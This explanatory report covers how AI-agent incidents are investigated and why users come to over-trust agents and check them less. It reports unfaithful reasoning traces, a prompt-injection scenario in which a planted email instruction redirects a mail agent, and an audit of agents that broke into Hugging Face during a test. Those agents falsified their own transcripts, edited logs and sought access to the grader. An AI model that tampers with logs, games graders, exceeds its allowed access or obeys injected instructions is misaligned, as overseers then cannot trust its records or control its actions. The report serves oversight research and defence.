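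Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. If the same is true of injected instructions, an investigator can't conclude that an instruction had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

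Those hints mostly gave the answer away, so the models didn't have to work anything out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model could use a hint only by working through it step by step, its reasoning almost always showed that it had done so. Logged reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than the influence of a simple nudge like the marmalade instruction, which a model can follow without planning.

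An agent's explanation after the fact is even weaker evidence of why it acted, because the model would be reading the log and producing a plausible explanation, as any other reader could. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the non-deterministic behaviour of hacking agents is hard to explain both before and after the event, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for an incident. Experiments, when possible, reduce this difficulty. For example, if the agent's reasoning mentions a user preference, an investigator can delete the saved note recording that preference, rerun the agent and see whether the behaviour disappears.

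### The costs of keeping records

Recording an agent's run is easier than reading the record. Chawla and Koul's tool took about 23 millionths of a second to record each call in memory and used at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, although their test runs were much smaller than real ones. Huo and colleagues note that a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure, and that raw logs have no common format. OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for recording software activity, now includes conventions for agents.

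A complete record of the mail agent's activity would include every email the agent had opened, even those the user had since deleted, and anyone who broke into the log could read them. Chronicle removes secrets before it saves anything, but removing too much could destroy evidence. If a filter replaced the newsletter's text with "[marketing email]", the planted sentence would be lost. A developer could keep the full text encrypted for a limited time and give most staff a shortened version, but an attack discovered after the full text was deleted would be hard to reconstruct.

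Logs are less useful if the agent can alter them. An agent with access to its own log files might delete an entry because an attacker told it to, so the harness should keep the main record where the agent can't reach it. Even then, the harness might record a false result returned by a tool. If the agent sends email, the mail server's list of sent messages is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the harness.

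### An audit of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents based on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation.

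The two main sets of records were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The message board copy had 1.2 million entries, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and many of the files were split into hundreds of pieces. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read.

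The investigators initially had far fewer transcripts, about 285 after two visits, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In the new set, METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them and another six to a likely agent or script. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

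The investigators learned only on their third visit, from fuller records, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the log showed one command when a different one had run. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited log files they could access, but this did not affect METR's transcripts, which came from a separate logging system.

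Other gaps were accidental. When the computers running the agents reset, some recent activity disappeared from the transcripts. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, half of the estimates were off by no more than about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

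No small team could read this much in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. When an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled the investigators. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely heavily on Sol's work.

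The agents' reasoning helped explain why they kept looking for ways to cheat after they had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. It showed that they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way, although OpenAI's test had no such check. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, but the investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

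METR had detailed records of what the research model behind about 95% of the agents had done, but couldn't run it again to measure how likely the behaviour was to recur. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible, and that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says these removals didn't affect anything important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

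### Legal duties and yearly audits

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. An amendment delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

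A personal mail agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that sorted job applications probably would. For most systems, the Act sets out what the logs should make possible but doesn't list every field they must contain. An operator might therefore comply and still lack the saved notes or web pages needed to explain an attack. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. If an agent saved a malicious note in January and acted on it in September, the log of the original attack could be gone.

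Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but an agent may change within a year. An auditor might test the mail agent in January, then the provider might update the model in March and the developer might add a calendar tool in May. The saved notes may change every day. The attack success rate measured in January would be sound evidence about the agent at that time, but by June that combination of model, tools and memory would no longer exist.

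The auditor can still examine how the operator handled those changes. Version records would show when each one happened, and a random sample of runs from the whole year would show more than a demonstration on the day of the audit. But agents can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this variation complicates compliance audits, since an auditor can't simply compare each run with one approved sequence of actions.

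The auditor could also check whether the operator repeated its security tests after every change. Chawla and Koul suggest re-running tests based on recorded incidents whenever developers change the code. Because these tests don't call a real model, they cost almost nothing to run, but they can't detect a change in the model. After March's update, the mail agent would still pass all of them, even if the new model saved every note a stranger asked it to. To find out whether it did, the operator would have to run the new model on fresh copies of the planted emails.

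## How fluent and confident agents gain trust

Users mostly judge the mail agent by its summaries, which can sound as confident after a successful attack as they normally do. An agent's confident tone can therefore increase users' trust without being evidence that it did its work properly.

Researchers measure either stated trust, such as how likely people say an answer is to be right, or actual reliance, such as whether they accept an answer without checking it. One user may rate the mail agent nine out of ten and still check the Sent folder every evening, while another calls it unreliable and never checks. Over-trust is a matter of reliance, so experiments that collect only ratings provide indirect evidence of it.

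### Perceived and actual accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's accuracy from its text alone. They showed each participant 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice exam questions and others were trivia. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations.

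On the exam questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. To measure this, the researchers grouped the judgements by stated probability and compared that probability with the share of answers in each group that were right. For example, if people give ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six are, that group is off by 30 percentage points. The average error across groups was much larger for people than for the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

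Participants also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Model's internal probability | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers could learn little of it from the prose. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people may overestimate accuracy less on easier questions.

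The experiments also measured reliance by having participants answer the exam questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. This isn't clearly over-trust, since most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to do better. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Fluent prose

People tend to treat information that is easy to take in as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Clumsy writing can be a fair warning that a person was careless or out of their depth, but writing quality is a poor guide to a language model's accuracy because the model can write smoothly about things it has got wrong.

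Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 patients' questions from an online health service. Based on reviews by four physicians, the researchers classed 44% of the answers as low in accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people rated a selection of answers from doctors and GPT-3 without knowing who had written them.

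Participants judged the inaccurate AI answers valid 87% of the time and the doctors' answers 81% of the time. Average trust was 4.06 out of 5 for the inaccurate answers and 3.85 for the doctors'. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the inaccurate answers did about as well as the doctors'. Participants also said they would be about as likely to follow the inaccurate advice as the doctors' advice. They were imagining themselves as patients when they reported their trust and intentions.

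Fluency is a plausible explanation, because participants found the AI answers easier to understand. The doctors' answers were often rough, and one misspelled "circulation". But the two sets of answers also differed in content, and their scores on a standard readability measure did not differ significantly. A direct test would be to give people the same advice in polished and clumsy prose.

An experiment by Anderl and colleagues (2024) varied something close to fluency. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people in the experiment found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and became worse at spotting inaccuracies. Credibility is again a form of stated trust, and a conversation differs from an article in more than fluency.

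### Stated confidence

People often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works fairly well among people whose reputations suffer when they are confidently wrong.

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, the 179 participants thought the answer was more likely to be right with each step up in confidence. This is strong evidence that wording affects stated trust, because the researchers varied the wording independently of whether the answer was correct.

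Expressed uncertainty can therefore be useful if it matches the model's internal probability. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the judgements where it did. In that subset, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own exam answers were no more accurate, however, because they didn't know enough to replace the answers they could see were doubtful.

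The mail agent's user is often better placed to check. If the agent wrote "I am not sure this invoice is from your supplier", the user could phone the supplier. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, and warns that people may then rely too much on wrong answers.

Users also respond to warnings in different ways. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study that used medical questions, many participants checked the answers even when the model gave no uncertainty information. Some trusted the model regardless, and several complained that they couldn't tell how it arrived at its certainty values.

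### Length and detail

Readers who can't evaluate an argument may judge it by its length, a shortcut sometimes called the length heuristic. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations in the same experiment in which they varied confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence.

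Longer explanations made people think answers were more accurate but didn't help them identify errors. Participants ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, not a meaningful difference.

Si and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Yazan and colleagues, asked people to check factual claims. Those with help from ChatGPT worked faster than those who read Wikipedia passages, and were about as accurate overall. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, they became less accurate, so they were relying on it.

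A detailed report from the mail agent has the same two effects. "I read four emails, answered the one about Thursday's lunch and found nothing else urgent" sounds more careful than "Done", and it gives the user three claims to check. The extra detail helps only if the user checks those claims.

### An expert role

Authority bias is the tendency to give a statement more weight because of who seems to have made it. Shekar and colleagues tested for it by telling 100 people, at random, that a set of medical answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People rated the accurate AI answers more trustworthy when they thought a doctor had written them. The label made no detectable difference to trust in the inaccurate answers, and little difference to most other ratings.

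Knowing that an answer came from an AI can also lower people's ratings of good work. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's answers as less accurate and less complete than the doctors'. Six others who didn't know the source rated the two sets of answers about the same. The groups were very small and contained different people, so individual taste may explain some of the difference.

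These results concern stated trust. The "doctor" label also presented the answer as written by a human. An agent that calls itself "your tax adviser" makes a weaker claim, because the user knows it is software. The experiment doesn't show how much such a title would increase trust.

### Warmth and human-like conversation

According to the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, people judge others by their warmth and competence. A friendly manner is at most evidence of warmth, but it may affect whether people accept an answer.

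Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. About half the chatbots were neutral, while the others gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could search the web or ask another AI before choosing one of four options. The study measured how much they actually relied on the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

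With other factors held equal, the chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with it when it was wrong. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67%. But warmth had no significant effect on how often participants checked or on their accuracy. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the other two wrong options, which may be why agreement changed more clearly than accuracy. The statistical evidence for the effect on agreement was only moderately strong (p = 0.03), and the effect was one of many that the researchers tested.

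People's habits mattered more. 82 participants consulted ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. Participants who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to check other sources.

Earlier experiments disagree about the effect of warmth. Yazan and colleagues cite one in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, and another in which warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that people's stated trust in automation rose after they used a chatbot, but cites earlier findings that a very human appearance can cause discomfort and reduce trust if the system's abilities don't match it.

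### Seven days with an unseen partner

Human-like conversation may affect people most when they don't know they are talking to software. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend someone by text for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. The researchers asked volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person and the other was an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants didn't know that one of them was an AI, and the agent had instructions to deny it. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

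The agent and the human partner both followed a plan based on scammers' methods but kept the conversation platonic. The agent's software added typing errors, broke long messages into bursts and delayed its replies. At the end of the week, participants reported more emotional trust in the agent and a stronger connection with it than with the person. The agent's overall trust score was also higher (p = 0.007). It scored higher for reliability, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

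On the seventh day, the researchers also measured compliance by having each partner ask the participant to install a harmless app. When the agent asked, 46% of participants complied (roughly ten people), compared with 18% (roughly four) when the person asked.

These percentages are imprecise because there were so few participants. The requests also differed, since the agent recommended a productivity app and the person recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. Participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener", so it may have won more trust partly by being more attentive.

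A few participants briefly suspected that the agent was an AI, but nearly all of them dropped the suspicion. When it forgot someone's name, an excuse about being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, though the researchers suspect that hindsight made the clues look more obvious. Because the participants believed they were trusting a person, the result can't show how quickly people would trust an agent they know is software.

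### Persuasion without trust

An agent can change someone's mind without gaining their trust. A shopper may distrust a salesman and still find one of his arguments convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

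In the first three experiments, the partner argued for a position on a UK policy question. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7p.

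The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This resembles the effect of longer explanations, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. Confident language doesn't explain the advantage, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, although it also hedged less.

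Whether participants felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants to rely on their partner for anything else, such as handling their mail. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give.

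### Rejecting good advice

People also trust automated advice too little. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to avoid an automated adviser, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative, and especially after seeing it make a mistake. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2024), cited by Yazan and colleagues, found that some users hesitated to accept predictions from a model that was substantially more accurate than people, and that explanations didn't solve the problem.

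Yazan and colleagues saw the same reluctance in their own experiment. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected its answer even when it was right. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived difficulty, a typical difference between responses, cut the odds of accepting a right answer by almost 80% and the odds of accepting a wrong one by about 85%. Sceptical participants rejected right answers along with wrong ones because they couldn't reliably tell which questions the chatbot would get wrong.

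A mistake can lower trust only if the user notices it. The mail agent's user would probably notice if the agent called a colleague by the wrong name, but might never see a stray "marmalade" in the Sent folder. Even when users do notice a mistake, they may react less strongly if the agent seems human-like. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more forgiving of errors by a more human-like chatbot, much as the WhatsApp participants excused a forgotten name.

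### How rapid "rapid trust" is

Trust in a single answer can form quickly and without any relationship with the model, since people are willing to rate an answer highly after reading one explanation. The WhatsApp study comes closer to the everyday meaning of trust, but it measured trust in each partner only once, at the end of the week, so we can't tell whether that trust formed on the first evening or built up over all seven days.

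Neither result shows that people would soon let an agent act alone with their money or mailbox. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that agents can seem confident, warm and empathetic without being competent. They recommend judging trust by what people delegate, what they verify and when they intervene. Their paper is a review, and it cites evidence that people who choose to use chatbots more heavily also become more dependent on them, but this evidence doesn't establish which causes the other.

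A direct test would give people email agents that make the same mistakes but differ in manner, some warm and certain, others neutral and hedged. The researchers would record which actions each user allowed without checking. The test would have to run for weeks so that users also had time to judge the agent by its record.

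## How repeated success reduces checking

After two months, the mail agent's user can judge it by its record as well as its manner. Every summary the user has checked against the mailbox was accurate, so each check has felt a little more like wasted time. Engineers and psychologists saw the same problem in industrial plants and cockpits decades before mail agents existed.

### Monitoring a machine that seldom fails

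In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how, once a computer runs an industrial plant, the operators' remaining job is to watch for the rare occasion when it goes wrong and then take over. She cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She also argues that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down its readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

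The plant's owners also ask the operator to judge the computer's decisions, even though they installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The description only partly fits the mail agent, whose user could judge any single email but lacks the time to judge them all. It fits a coding agent better when the user couldn't have written the code.

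Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who ran it by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, and someone who only monitors lacks that feel when an alarm sounds. Similarly, a user who hasn't read their own mail for two months may not know enough about what is going on to notice that something is missing from an agent's summary.

Bainbridge recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Control systems often hide a fault instead, by compensating for it until it is too large to control. An agent can also hide a fault. If it can't open an attachment and guesses the contents from the subject line, its summary reads as smoothly as if it had read the attachment.

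Later research called this complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. People usually hand their mail to an agent because they have other things to do, so their attention is nearly always divided.

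Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. The mail agent's user would make an omission error by missing an urgent email that the summary left out, and a commission error by paying a fake invoice that the agent had called genuine. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams.

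### Missing what seldom appears

Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target, even when they are actively looking for it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, warned about this problem in tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss it. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

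Real targets can be even rarer. Cancer screeners and airport baggage checkers find them in well under 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare.

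Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should demand stronger evidence of an attack when attacks are rare, and will miss a larger share of them as a result. Psychologists call this a shift in criterion. Suppose that 80% of emails carrying an attack have some odd feature, and so do 2% of harmless ones (these numbers are invented). If half of all emails carried an attack, an email with the odd feature would be an attack about 98% of the time. If only one in a hundred did, it would be an attack about 29% of the time. But being right as often as possible is the wrong aim for a baggage checker, because a missed knife does far more harm than an unnecessary bag search.

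Other misses come from haste or inattention. People who keep answering "nothing there" start to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

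The effect is also hard to remove. One idea is to plant extra targets so that they seem less rare, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this method detected no more cancers than having two people read each scan. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) applied this research to computer security. According to the security company Kaspersky, 33 students in the experiment handled email in which 1%, 5% or 20% of messages had malicious attachments. The rarer the attachments, the worse the students were at spotting them. The sample was small, and students may not behave like office workers.

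Sawyer and Hancock also consider whether someone could deliberately make an opponent less alert in this way. An attacker wouldn't need to do this to most users, because attacks on agents are already rare in most mailboxes. An attacker who sends one hostile email a year will probably meet a less alert user than an attacker who sends one a day.

In all these search tasks, the target was in front of the person looking for it, but an agent's summary may leave out what its reader needs to find.

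### Checking a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check what an AI agent has done. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One said that once the system was clearly doing a good job, "I become mindless". Another said that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". Because these were memories of everyday use, the researchers then ran an experiment.

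In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible failure for another and code with a silent defect for the third. The order varied between participants. They had to get each program through automatic checks before submitting it, and were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Code with a visible failure did not pass the checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem, while code with a silent defect passed.

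In one task, for example, the program had to add up the charges on members' accounts. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. The result of one other attempt was lost. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Because the rate depended so heavily on the defect, a different set of six defects could have produced a quite different overall figure.

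After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their program met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures, they gave a 4 or a 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so asking users how sure they are would reveal little about whether they had missed a defect.

Few of the failures happened because participants did no checking. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they went beyond the required automatic checks, for example by running the program with their own inputs. The table shows what caused the 43 failures.

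| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Some participants simply asked the agent to "check" its own code. This would have looked like diligent testing to an observer or in a log of their activity.

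Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Working more slowly may have helped them find the defect, but they may also have spent some of the extra time fixing it.

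Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They made extra checks about as often as before, but those checks more often tested something relevant. One participant who had failed a task that seemed to go well concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain some of the improvement. The mail agent's user gets no such report and would have to discover a missed attack some other way.

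### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. A single success seems to have been enough to make them less careful.

The second group had only six people, which is a small sample for that conclusion. Each of them attempted two of these tasks (one result was lost), so the 11 attempts weren't independent. Even if they had been, the Wilson interval for one success in 11 runs from about 2% to 38%. The two groups also faced a different mix of tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

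The comparison with the remaining participants makes this result harder to interpret. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, people fixed 14 of 36, or 39%. If a visible failure briefly raises vigilance and the effect then wears off, the fix rate in the group with a correct task in between should fall back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The correct task may have made people more relaxed than they were at the start, or these six people may have been unlucky or unusually trusting. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants fixed 40% of all the silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13.

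The agents in this experiment were faulty but had not been attacked. The researchers chose defects that would pass the automatic checks, but an attacker could also choose actions that a particular user was unlikely to examine. Participants could read and run the code, whereas the mail agent's user may see only a summary.

The experiment also did not test a long run of success. The agent's code was wrong in four of every six tasks, and participants still missed most of the silent defects. The evidence that months of good performance reduce checking comes from the interviews and the older research on automation.

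### What fifty good sessions show

Suppose the user has had 50 sessions with the mail agent and noticed no failures. A simple way to turn this record into an estimate is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and update it after each session. After n sessions with f failures, the average estimate is:

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

With no failures in 50 sessions, this gives 1/52, or about 2%. That is a reasonable guess if tomorrow's mail resembles the mail of the past 50 sessions.

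An email from an attacker doesn't resemble that mail. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack, the chance that any of the 50 did is about 5%, so the record almost certainly contains no evidence of how the agent responds to attacks. Applied to attacks alone, the same formula has n = 0 and f = 0, which gives 1/2. This estimate of 50% reflects only the user's lack of evidence, and the true rate could be far lower, but nothing in the 50 sessions justifies replacing it with 2%. If the agent had faced one attack and resisted it, the estimate would fall only to 1/3.

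The record also omits failures that the user didn't notice. Suppose the agent fails in 5% of sessions and the user notices 40% of those failures. The user would then notice a failure in only 2% of sessions and have a 36% chance of noticing none in 50 sessions. A record of 50 apparently clean sessions would contain about 1.5 unnoticed failures on average.

Less checking can therefore make the agent look more reliable. If a user who noticed 80% of failures now notices 40%, the noticed failure rate falls from 4% of sessions to 2%. The agent seems to fail half as often although it hasn't changed, which gives the user a reason to check even less.

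### When a better agent lets more failures through

The share of sessions that end in an undetected failure is:

p(1 − d)

Here p is the agent's failure rate, and d is the chance that, when the agent fails, the user notices in time to act. The value of d is different from the share of sessions the user checks. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants made extra checks in 92% of their attempts at tasks with silent defects, but fixed only 39% of the defects.

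The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent and user | p | d | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, careful user | 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Better agent, equally careful user | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Better agent, less careful user | 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Much better agent, user who never checks | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |

The better agent fails only 40% as often as the old one, but the user relaxes and misses 60% of its failures, up from 20%. As a result, more failures go undetected overall.

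Improving an agent's reliability reduces unnoticed failures whenever the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the share of failures the user misses rises. If the new agent fails 2% of the time, the user must notice more than half of those failures to do better than the old agent's 1% rate of unnoticed failures. If the new agent fails less than 1% of the time, it does better even if the user never checks.

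Noticed failures also do harm, because each takes time to put right. The old agent produced them in 4% of sessions, while the better agent with the less careful user produces them in 0.8%. If an undetected failure does less than 16 times as much harm as a noticed one, the better agent still does less harm overall. For a wrong greeting the ratio might be two or three, but for a payment that nobody can recover it could be in the hundreds. How far d falls as agents improve is unknown, because Dissanayake and colleagues didn't follow users through such a change.

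The result is worse for attacks if the agent improved only at handling ordinary mail. Suppose an update stops the agent misreading dates and invoices, but a planted instruction still works 10% of the time. The user sees fewer mistakes and checks less, so d falls from 80% to 40% for attacks too. The share of attacks that succeed unnoticed then rises from 2% to 6%, although the agent has not become more vulnerable.

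### When checking less makes sense

It would be wrong to treat every drop in checking as a failure of vigilance, because each check costs time. A check is worth making when:

p × q × L > c

Here q is the chance that the check catches a failure, L is the loss prevented by catching it, and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of failures, and an uncaught mistake about lunch takes an hour to sort out. At a failure rate of 5%, each check saves an average of 2.4 minutes, so it is just worth making. At 2%, each check saves only about one minute, so a user who stops checking these replies after the agent improves that much is right to do so.

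If the mistake were a wrong payment that cost the equivalent of 40 hours' work, the same two-minute check would save an average of 38 minutes even at the lower failure rate, so the user should keep checking.

Several participants in *Looks Fine to Me* reasoned this way. One said that "These tasks felt low stakes" and that they would have given a serious task more attention. The experiment may therefore underestimate how carefully people check when a mistake would hurt them. Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance. In their example, a personal assistant agent might reschedule a routine appointment on its own but should ask before it cancels an important meeting.

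Even the risk of attack may not justify checking every session. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack and 30% of attacks work, the chance of a successful attack is 0.03% per session. If the same two-minute check catches 80% of successful attacks, it is worth doing every session only when an attack would cause a loss of more than about 139 hours' work. Many people could reasonably decline to check, particularly if an attack would be hard to see in the summary and the check would really catch far fewer than 80%.

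Ordinary mistakes fall more or less anywhere, and most do little harm, but an attacker who writes an injection chooses the target and will aim for the payment or the confidential file. Much of the damage may also fall on the user's employer or contacts, so a user who considers only their own time will check less than those people would want.

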